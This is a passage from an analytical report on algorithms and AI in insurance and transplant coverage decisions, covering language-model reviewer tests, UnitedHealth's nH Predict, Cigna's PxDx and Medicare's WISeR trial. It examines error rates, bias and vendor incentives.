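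Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme prevented more deaths than the regional arrangements it replaced, though they suspect that national sharing of livers explains part of the improvement. More recent figures are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that between 6 and 12 percent of patients, depending on the year of the scheme, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme.

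The score remains in use. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated its estimates in October 2022, partly to deal with the cancer problem, and in May 2023 stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. In the formal review that followed, the charities asked for more weight on years gained beyond the five-year limit and for some measure of quality of life. The review committee has since finished, and NHS Blood and Transplant announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who published the criticism in 2023, would lead the implementation.

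### Missing facts and misleading averages

A program with the right target can still lack the facts it needs. Mello and colleagues note that medical records often contain little information about a patient's support outside the clinic. The chart of the woman with the broken hip may record that she can walk a few metres with a frame, but not that she lives alone up two flights of stairs. Coverage rules also change, and a model trained before a change may still flag a treatment the insurer now covers.

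Incomplete paperwork seems to cause many denials. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* describes radiation oncologists who began submitting requests through software built into their workflow. Insurers initially denied 2.6 percent of these requests (63 of 2,403), compared with 7.6 percent of earlier ones (314 of 4,148). The doctors' use of the main types of treatment did not change significantly, so the improvement probably came from better requests. However, some insurers may have become more lenient between the two periods.

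Programs can also produce false denials by applying an average to individual patients. Suppose half of patients with a certain injury need 10 days in a nursing facility and half need 24. A program that predicts the average, 17 days, for each new patient has made no statistical error, but a plan that stops paying on day 17 cuts off half of them a week early. NaviHealth's nH Predict also projected care needs from similar patients. Governments have made a comparable mistake by spreading a benefit claimant's yearly income evenly over periods in which she earned very different amounts. Averages are better suited to planning how many beds a facility needs.

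### Learning from past refusals

A model trained on an insurer's past decisions repeats their errors, and a test like CVS's, which uses such decisions as the standard, cannot reveal them. Mello and colleagues describe a further risk with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If the predictions reflect how the insurer has treated past appeals, the insurer has an incentive to keep rejecting them, because a record of rejections leads the tool to predict that future appeals will fail.

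Using real outcomes instead of past decisions would be better, but a refusal usually prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model wrongly treats people with short credit histories as bad risks. The lender turns them away, so it gets no repayment data that could correct the error in the next version of the model. If the model instead wrongly treats people as good risks, they default and the lender notices. New data therefore correct false approvals much more readily than false denials. An insurer has the same problem when it refuses a treatment, because it cannot observe how well the treatment would have worked.

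The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the requests that the model would refuse, then track the results. In the example with 925 refusals, approving one in 20 would give about 46 cases, too few for a precise estimate but enough to tell whether about half of the refusals are wrong or only a tenth. The insurer would pay for some unjustified treatments, but it would learn how often the model's refusals are wrong, which it cannot learn from its ordinary records. Where even a few false approvals would be dangerous, independent clinicians could review a random sample of refusals instead, although they would be judging the files and not the results of treatment.

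### Tests of language models as reviewers

Nearly all the published tests of language models as insurance reviewers use invented patients. One of the most informative comes from South Korea, where the national insurer has detailed rules for covering cancer drugs. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six models the official rules for 74 drug regimens. For each regimen, the models judged three cases: a patient who qualified, one who did not, and one whose file lacked a fact needed to decide.

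Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 88.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did well when the file was complete. When a fact was missing, they recognised the gap in only 45 to 70 percent of cases and nearly always erred towards approval, calling 28 to 50 percent of the incomplete cases eligible and at most 5 percent ineligible. The six models made 235 errors in total, 196 of them by filling in missing information. Prompting the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

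In South Korea the insurer reviews claims after treatment, so a hospital that trusted a model's mistaken approval could give the drug and then lose the payment. The models also failed to approve between 1.4 and 6.8 percent of the patients who qualified, though some of those answers were requests for more information rather than refusals. If a model outright refused 6.8 percent of qualifying patients, and unjustified requests for coverage were as rare as in the earlier example, more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

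A model that has to choose without enough information may rely on details that should not matter. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to act as an insurer's medical reviewer and choose between two ways of rebuilding a patient's tongue after cancer surgery: a flap of tissue from the forearm, or a simpler and cheaper skin graft. They kept the medical facts the same, changed the patient's age, race, address or habits, and ran each version 100 times, for 19,900 decisions in all. Race never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations, but among 30-year-old men it approved the flap for 73 percent of Asian patients, 60 percent of White patients and 30 percent of Black patients.

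The racial preference in those figures was not stable. It reversed when the prompt also gave the patient's social status, with GPT-4o approving the flap for 57 percent of high-status Black patients and 24 percent of high-status White patients. The researchers had deliberately left out facts about the tumour that would normally settle the choice. When they added those facts and said that the flap should give better results, approval rose to at least 98 percent for every combination of race with age and sex or with social status. The added information removed most of the disparity in this test, but approval remained lower for people with a history of substance use, at 77 percent for heavy drinkers and 60 percent for users of illegal drugs.

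Letting models answer that they cannot decide might also help. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) describes a test built from past insurance appeals in New York and California, with "insufficient information" as one of three possible answers. The same facts can lead to different results under different contracts or state rules, and a description such as "My hospital stay was denied" gives no basis for a prediction. The Korean results suggest that this option is only a partial solution, since those models had it and often did not use it.

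Handling a whole case is harder than judging a prepared summary. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulated an insurer in which a model had to take in a request, find the relevant policy in a handbook of 1,290 documents, move the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3 percent of these tasks correctly. A single wrong step counted as failure, so this does not mean that it got 59 percent of coverage decisions wrong. The study also lacked a strong human baseline.

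Some models were much more consistent than others. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all three times on 40 percent of the insurer's tasks, just below its average success rate. GPT-5.5 averaged 32 percent but succeeded all three times on only 12 percent, so a patient whose request went to it could get a different result on a different day. When GPT-5.5 was given 25 cases in one session, its success rate fell to 2.7 percent, largely because it left cases unfinished, which means a longer wait for patients in hospital.

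Invented facts accounted for only 0.8 percent of failures in this test across insurer, provider and care-management tasks. Errors of medical or procedural judgment accounted for 35.4 percent and misread policy criteria for 13.2 percent. Inventions may also matter less than omissions in doctors' requests to insurers. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models wrote request letters for 45 fictional patients. The letters contained no detected clinical inventions but lacked administrative details such as billing codes. An insurer could reject a medically sound request solely because those details are missing.

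The best models now available are newer than the ones in these tests and probably make fewer mistakes. Mello and colleagues found that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they use, so it is hard to say whether insurers' own systems do better.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of real deployment. It describes a system that used GPT-4o to check about 80,000 applications to a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. The system compared each application with its supporting documents and marked each item as either matching or needing a manual check. Human reviewers made the decisions. In a sample of 200 applications with about 7,000 items, the system was correct on 88 percent of items, which leaves about four errors per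 application. Most errors were minor, such as misspellings and false alerts.

Reviewers worked about 20 percent faster with the system, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent. Marques and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but the applications handled before and after the change may have differed, and a low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions were right.

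## Prediction and bulk-review tools used by health insurers

Much of the litigation and press coverage about software in US health insurance concerns two programs. UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and Cigna's PxDx selects bills for doctors to refuse in bulk. With both, a doctor formally makes the refusal, so the dispute is mostly about how much the software determines the outcome before the doctor gets involved.

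### How nH Predict works

Suppose the woman with the broken hip gets her nursing-facility stay approved, and her insurer uses naviHealth to manage it. A naviHealth care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, enters the details that nH Predict needs. The program compares her with past patients in a database of about six million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). It then produces a report on what to expect. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families, describes the report's contents, which include how much function she may regain, how intensive her therapy will be, how many days she will stay, her risk of returning to hospital, how much help she will need afterwards, and where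 similar patients went when they left.

If the report projects 17 days, the coordinator uses that figure to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's case, although the company says the coordinator's clinical judgment determines the schedule. On the review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny coverage. The medical director considers whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. If he decides that home visits from a therapist would be enough, the facility gives her a notice that her coverage is ending.

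NaviHealth has roughly 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or about 16 coordinators per director. The coordinators decide whom to refer and when, and therefore largely determine which patients a physician considers refusing.

The projection can help a family prepare, for example by arranging a carer and ordering safety equipment if they expect her home in two and a half weeks. But it can also affect her coverage by changing when reviews happen, even if the physician never sees it. Suppose each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage for a patient who still qualifies, and she needs 28 days of care. With reviews on days 7, 14 and 21, she has about a 14 percent chance of losing coverage too early. If the coordinator instead reviews her on day 14 and every third day after that, the chance rises to about 23 percent because there are five reviews, even though the reviewers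 are no stricter.

### Whether staff had to follow the projection

The most serious allegation is that naviHealth pressured its coordinators to follow the projections. Reporters at the health news site STAT found that the company had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that employees who did not stick closely to the projections risked losing their jobs, according to their summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Potter dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the program was only a guide.

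A 1 percent target is very tight. For 100 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, it allows 17 extra days in total, which a single patient who stays twice as long as projected would use up. If the projections are accurate on average, the average across many patients might still meet the target without anyone cutting a stay short, but individual coordinators could not count on this. In the earlier example, half of patients need 10 days, half need 24, and the program projects 17 for everyone. If every patient stayed exactly as long as needed, a coordinator with 20 such patients would land within 1 percent of the projection less than one time in five. If managers held coordinators to the target individually, most would have to change somebody's stay or explain why they had missed it.

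UnitedHealth Group gives a different account. It says that only physicians deny coverage on medical grounds, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators have not used the program in any part of prior authorization since May 2023. According to the company, naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which provide more intensive care than nursing facilities.

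Both accounts could be true. A physician might judge every file honestly without seeing a projection, while coordinators with a target to meet sent her the files of patients nearing their projected last day. UnitedHealth's statement that physicians don't rely on the program would then be accurate, but the program would still have helped determine who lost coverage.

The individual cases don't settle whether anyone enforced the projections. A lawyer for the patient whose 2019 document projected 16.6 days told the Senate that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The timing is consistent with enforcement, but if coordinators schedule reviews around the projected date, denials will cluster there even if nobody is trying to enforce the projection. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the lawsuit, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation,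 and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit blames nH Predict for the cutoff, which UnitedHealth denies.

Comparing projected and actual stays for thousands of patients would be much more informative. If nH Predict only forecasts, actual stays should vary around its projections about as much as they did before coordinators began using the tool. If they now vary much less, the projections are probably influencing how long patients stay. UnitedHealth should have the records for this test. Disciplinary records could also show whether coordinators were penalized for missing the target, but the company opposed handing over employees' pay and disciplinary records, calling the request irrelevant and burdensome. By February 2026 it had produced nearly 55,000 pages of other material.

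The 90 percent error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it does not measure how accurate the projections are.

The program's role in admissions is also disputed. According to notes in a January 2022 presentation obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a coordinator completed nH Predict while the patient was in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare replied that the notes were wrong if they implied that the program made admission decisions. However, the company also said that coordinators stopped using it in prior authorization in May 2023, which implies that they had used it there before. Most likely, coordinators consulted the program about admissions and physicians made the denials. It is unclear how much the program's projections influenced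 those decisions.

### Denials before and after naviHealth took over

The figures most often cited against nH Predict come from the Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay). The rate rose to 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all requests barely changed over the same period, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The company announced in March 2021 that it was moving post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement.

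The subcommittee also obtained figures from Humana and CVS, which allow a comparison by type of facility:

| Share of requests denied, 2019 and 2022 | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

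A rise in denials after a company adopts a tool does not show that the tool caused it, because other things changed too. Medicare relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare was also testing the model that sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", and it approved another program that points reviewers to evidence in the file. It is also uncertain when the tool came into use. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began some work for its plans in July 2019, so nH Predict may have been in use for part of the "before" period.

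UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities increased ninefold, probably because of something the company did. Humana and CVS faced the same pandemic and the same Medicare rules, but their denial rates for these facilities changed by less than one percentage point.

nH Predict is less likely to have been the main cause of the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities stayed between 4.5 and 7.1 percent throughout these years. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose by 28 and 30 percentage points in the two settings where it says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The subcommittee's figures imply that UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more post-acute denials in 2022 than in 2019, and that those two settings accounted for about 40 percent of the increase. If the company's account of where it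 uses nH Predict is right, a general tightening of review explains the pattern better.

Insurers can tighten review without new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022, after training sessions in which it reminded reviewers how expensive these hospitals are. Some of the increase was a return to the pre-pandemic rate of 57.3 percent.

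There is no clear sign that refusals of admission fell after coordinators stopped using nH Predict in admission decisions. A fall would be expected if the program had been driving the refusals. HHS OIG found that in June 2024, over a year later, naviHealth denied 14 percent of nursing-facility requests, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. NaviHealth works for several insurers, so its 14 percent is not directly comparable with UnitedHealthcare's 12.6 percent in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates were somewhat lower than in 2022 but still high in the two settings where the company says it does not use the program, at 66 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 71 percent for long-term hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*.

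A more basic limitation is that these figures cover requests for admission, while the strongest allegations about nH Predict concern ending a stay too early. An insurer could approve every admission, stop paying for every patient on day 17, and still have a denial rate of zero in the table above.

Two senators have asked insurers for the missing numbers. In a letter included in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, they ask Humana how many end-of-coverage notices its members in nursing facilities received and how long those members had stayed by then. They also ask how many members won an appeal and then received another notice, and how soon. UnitedHealthcare and CVS received similar letters, and Humana had until 28 July 2026 to answer. So far, there is good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter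 about admissions, but little evidence that nH Predict was the main reason. It is still unclear whether the program shortened stays, though the reported 1 percent target is a good reason to suspect that it did.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx is much simpler than nH Predict. A doctor's bill to an insurer includes one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. PxDx checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis as a reason for the procedure. It makes no forecast about the patient, so it is more like a fixed rule. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed on behalf of Cigna members, alleges that the software groups mismatched claims into batches of hundreds or thousands, and that Cigna's doctors sign off on each batch without opening the patients' files.

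The complaint cites reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

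An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could come from a doctor who spends 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 claims, and she may have used that time to check that the rule was sound. For some claims that would be enough. If a policy always excludes a test for a particular diagnosis, nothing else in the patient's file can change the answer, and a doctor's signature adds very little. But medical necessity often depends on facts that two codes don't convey, such as the patient's earlier illnesses or the order in which symptoms appeared.

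Suzanne Kisting-Leung, one of the plaintiffs, had an ultrasound in August 2022 because her doctor suspected she was at risk of ovarian cancer. The scan found a cyst on her ovary. Two months later she learned that Cigna had refused to pay on the grounds that the scan was not medically necessary, and that she owed $198. According to the complaint, Cigna's policy treats this kind of scan as necessary when a doctor suspects disease in the pelvis. If that is right, either the billing codes did not reflect the doctor's suspicion or Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses was narrower than its policy. A reviewer who opened the file could probably have found the problem in a few minutes.

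Cigna has responded to criticism of PxDx by saying that the process concerns payment after patients have received care. This is an important difference from prior authorization, because patients do not have to wait for a decision before they are treated, although a patient who has had to pay for one scan may put off the next. The response is a weaker defence against the complaint about who pays and whether a doctor made the decision. Cigna's policies say that a medical director determines medical necessity.

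Appeals are also unlikely to expose a bad rule when the bills are small. The complaint says only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, a figure from KFF's data on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not from Cigna. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. Many people would rather pay $198 than spend an afternoon disputing it, so a mistake in the list of accepted diagnoses could affect thousands of patients before anyone at Cigna had reason to check it.

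### How many insurers use AI, and for what

State regulators found in a 2024 survey that 84 percent of insurers use AI or machine learning, but that figure includes any operational use, such as managing programmes for people with chronic diseases. Mello and colleagues give more relevant figures: 56 percent of the insurers surveyed used AI for some kind of utilization management, 44 percent for deciding claims and 37 percent for prior authorization.

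The survey counted companies rather than decisions, so an insurer that tries a program on one type of scan counts the same as one that runs every request through it. The survey is also two years old, and use has probably grown since.

Mello's team studied the tools in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. The analysis covered 21 predictive and generative tools, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The researchers drew on vendors' online advertising and on their own ethical assessments of tools that Stanford's health system had considered for its staff. Insurers can buy software that checks whether a request meets the coverage criteria, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. Hospitals and doctors can buy software that gathers the medical records, fills in the insurer's forms, drafts appeals and predicts which denials an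 appeal would reverse. A few vendors sell to both sides and try to get them to use the same criteria.

The study is a good guide to the tools on sale, but it cannot show how often they are wrong. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* notes that there are no public data on whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse. Mello criticises insurers for complaining that they are wrongfully vilified while withholding the information that would support them. The criticism is fair, since UnitedHealth could publish patients' projected and actual lengths of stay without identifying anyone.

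The "arms race" in the title is between insurers that automate review and doctors who automate requests and appeals. It could benefit patients if it leads to more complete requests and more challenges to bad denials. But insurers can predict appeals too. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases likely to be appealed, so that staff could act earlier. The stated aim was to make the correct decision the first time. However, if staff took extra care only with the flagged cases, patients who were less likely to appeal would get a less careful review, and their wrongful denials would be less likely to come to light.

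### Software that may approve but not deny

Like the organisations that MACPAC interviewed, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate subcommittee that their software may approve requests but not deny them. This rule is a safeguard because it prevents a program from issuing thousands of medical refusals on its own. It still leaves many requests that software could approve, since Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93 percent of requests between 2019 and 2023.

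Large insurers have also pledged to give more approvals instantly. That would help the patients who get them, but an insurer can keep such a pledge without reducing its denials. If it approves 85 of every 100 requests, it can make 80 of those approvals instant and still deny the same 15 requests. Since the Senate report of October 2024, insurers have claimed to be cutting back on prior authorization. Blumenthal and his colleague Josh Hawley argue that HHS OIG's findings cast doubt on those claims, but the findings use data from June 2024, so they cannot show whether insurers kept promises they made later.

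The approve-only rule also does not change insurers' financial incentives. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 denials of the same kind of request had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. Many of those denials may have been correct, and the purpose of review is to avoid unnecessary spending. Still, by these estimates, CVS had far more to gain from denials than from faster approvals. Earlier that year, it had given low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

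Managers' targets can pressure the people who review the remaining requests. In January 2022, a senior CVS employee proposed a goal for how often staff referred requests to physicians. The subcommittee interpreted the reply from the employee's boss as linking the success of efforts to cut unnecessary referrals to the physicians' denial rate for those requests. If so, a nurse would look good when physicians denied the requests she referred, and a physician who approved many of them would make the process look wasteful.

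The software's output may also influence the reviewer. CVS acknowledged that its reviewers could see the programs' recommendations, but said it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them. Hiding the recommendations would only partly solve the problem, because a reviewer who knows that the software has already approved the easy requests also knows that it did not approve this one.

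Government guidance does little to keep predictions from influencing reviewers. In February 2024 the Medicare agency told insurers that they could use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but that they must base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The subcommittee objected that the agency had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the reviewer's view of those circumstances. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and adopt rules to limit the tools' influence on reviewers. The agency had earlier declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in each decision, saying the effort outweighed the benefit.

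An insurer could measure part of this influence cheaply. It could mix unlabeled copies of requests the software has already approved into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. The patients would keep their approvals, so the test would not harm them. If reviewers refused many of these requests, the insurer should have independent physicians examine them to find out whether the software is too lenient or the reviewers are refusing requests because they are in the queue.

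## Medicare's trial of AI review in six states

Since January 2026, the federal government has been testing AI review in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures, and they earn a share of the savings when it doesn't pay. Private insurers can keep most records of their review software private, but this is harder for the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's internal records and has published about 1,800 pages of them.

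### States, vendors and services

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the trial through 2031. It assigned one vendor to each state: Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma, Innovaccer to Ohio, Virtix Health to Washington and Zyter to Arizona, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*.

Doctors in these states had rarely had to ask traditional Medicare for permission. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1 percent of spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care (Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*). The trial extends it to 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis.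 Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and treatments for impotence. Skin substitutes are included only in states where Medicare already has local coverage rules for them. Emergency care is exempt.

### The route of a request

Suppose a man in Washington State has chronic back pain, and his doctor recommends an epidural injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor can ask for prior authorization, or she can give the injection first and let the vendor review her bill before Medicare pays it.

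If the doctor seeks approval before the procedure, she sends the request to Virtix directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Virtix checks that the patient, doctor and procedure fall within the trial, and dismisses requests with missing or invalid details without considering medical need. Its software and clinical staff then compare the file with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

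Virtix can approve a request by software alone, but a clinician must review every denial. The doctor may resubmit a denied request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. But neither she nor her patient can file a formal Medicare appeal at this stage, because appeals apply to denied claims and there is no claim until she has given the injection. To get an appeal, she would have to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not cover the treatment, treat him anyway and submit a claim that Medicare is bound to deny. Doing so is a large financial risk when the procedure is expensive.

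If she skips prior authorization, the regional contractor holds her bill while Virtix asks for the medical records. She has 45 days to send them, and Virtix then has three days to decide. If she sends nothing, the contractor denies the claim. Her patient gets treatment without waiting, but she may not get paid, in which case Medicare will also refuse to pay for services linked to the procedure. Before the trial, she would have run little risk of such a review. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, cites an earlier finding that staff manually reviewed less than 1 percent of Medicare claims.

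From July 2026, vendors could exempt doctors from the process if the doctors had submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved. An exemption lasts at least a year.

### The government's reasons and safeguards

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a reason to provide too many. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that unnecessary procedures also expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection, and that doctors will benefit from knowing in advance whether Medicare will pay. CMS had reason to think that software could speed up these decisions. Its *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans told the agency they could approve requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear.

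Targeting a few services with known overuse is sensible, but the savings may be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes accounted for the vast majority of spending on the selected services, and spending on them had grown largely because of higher prices. Prior authorization doesn't lower prices, and CMS has separately changed what it pays for these products nationwide.

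To prevent wrongful denials, CMS relies mainly on clinician review, audits and financial penalties. It audits vendors' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and can expel a vendor that makes too many mistakes. Private insurers also offer clinician review, and automation bias can weaken it in both settings. Patients may also not know that a clinician reviewed their case. A man named Magnuson, whose doctors requested an epidural injection three times and were denied each time, told BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that he had learned the decision came from AI and not a person. If the vendor followed CMS's rules, a clinician reviewed all three denials, though perhaps only briefly.

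### What a vendor earns from a denial

CMS pays nothing for an approval. For each denial that stands, it pays the vendor:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare has recently paid in that state when patients received the service. It includes most other items on the same bill but not the patient's share. The discount, d, is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the trial. It keeps vendors from earning money for savings Medicare was already making. It is probably small for most services because Medicare closely reviewed so few claims. The quality multiplier, q, is 100 percent for vendors that earn at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for those that earn 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for the rest.

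Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the benchmark for a procedure is $2,000 and the discount is 4 percent. For a denial that stands, a vendor with top marks earns $2,000 × 0.96 × 0.25, or $480, and a vendor with the worst possible marks earns $432.

The $48 difference is a weak penalty. If careless reviewing led to 12 percent more denials that stood, the vendor would earn more with the lowest quality score than by reviewing carefully and getting the highest. CMS can also withhold payments or end the contract, and the threat of losing several years of business may matter much more to a vendor than the multiplier.

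CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives vendors other reasons to avoid wrongful denials. A vendor gets no payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, and it must return the money if a later appeal succeeds. It also bears the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service.

These rules deter wrongful denials only if doctors contest most of them. Suppose a clinician's review costs the vendor $60 for the original denial and another $60 if the doctor resubmits, an automatic approval costs almost nothing, and every doctor who resubmits wins the first time. The vendor then profits on average from wrongful denials unless doctors get at least 78 percent of them reversed. Resubmitting is easier than appealing, so doctors probably resubmit after more than 18 percent of denials, the appeal rate for nursing-facility denials in Medicare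 Advantage. But some patients will give up, and the vendor keeps the payment for each one who does. Under the guide's criteria, it also seems to keep the payment if the doctor waits more than 120 days to ask again, even if the new request is approved.

A vendor keeps a smaller share of each saving than a Medicare Advantage insurer does, but the vendor has no members to lose if it denies too much care.

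CMS could have avoided this incentive by paying vendors for their reviews, as it pays the regional contractors. But a vendor could collect a flat fee for approving every request without reviewing it. A fee with penalties for both wrong approvals and wrong denials, measured by auditing randomly chosen cases, would give vendors a better reason to be accurate.

### Delays and denials in the first months

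CMS launched the programme six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and at least one vendor that they needed more time. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) published about the first 1,000 pages of records on the programme in September. Status reports from the early months describe many requests that took longer than the promised 72 hours to answer, including one that took 83 days.

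Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released over 800 more pages in October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The pages include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six vendors. Hanson described these letters for Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Later that month, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. In March, it told Virtix that doctors had complained about blank or incomplete letters, and it questioned the company's pattern of denials. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

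Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined the trial about a month after the others and was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

The 72-hour limit also applies only to the vendor's own work. When a doctor sends a request through the regional contractor, the time the contractor takes to pass it on and return the answer does not count. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who published the results, wants to repeal the programme, but CMS's own letters make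 long delays easy to believe.

EFF reports that two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Virtix's denial rate is far higher than is usual in Medicare Advantage, but this does not necessarily indicate error. CMS chose these services for their history of misuse, and doctors new to the process probably submitted many incomplete files. If the count includes resubmissions, some patients may also be counted more than once. Virtix's denials are the most worrying because the agency that wrote the rules also had doubts about them.

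About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it had not finished or fully tested its software and would approve every request until it had. It argued that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Some features were still unfinished or untested in April.

Even so, some of the angriest complaints in the records come from Ohio, where Innovaccer handles the requests. In a feedback survey in March, one respondent described patients phoning in tears because their procedures were on hold. Another said they had watched three patients cry at the bedside while waiting for an answer about kyphoplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a broken vertebra. A third reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, which Medicare's claims system issues and doctors need to bill for an approved procedure. If Innovaccer was still approving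 every request in March, administrative failure rather than bad judgments by an AI system caused these patients' distress.

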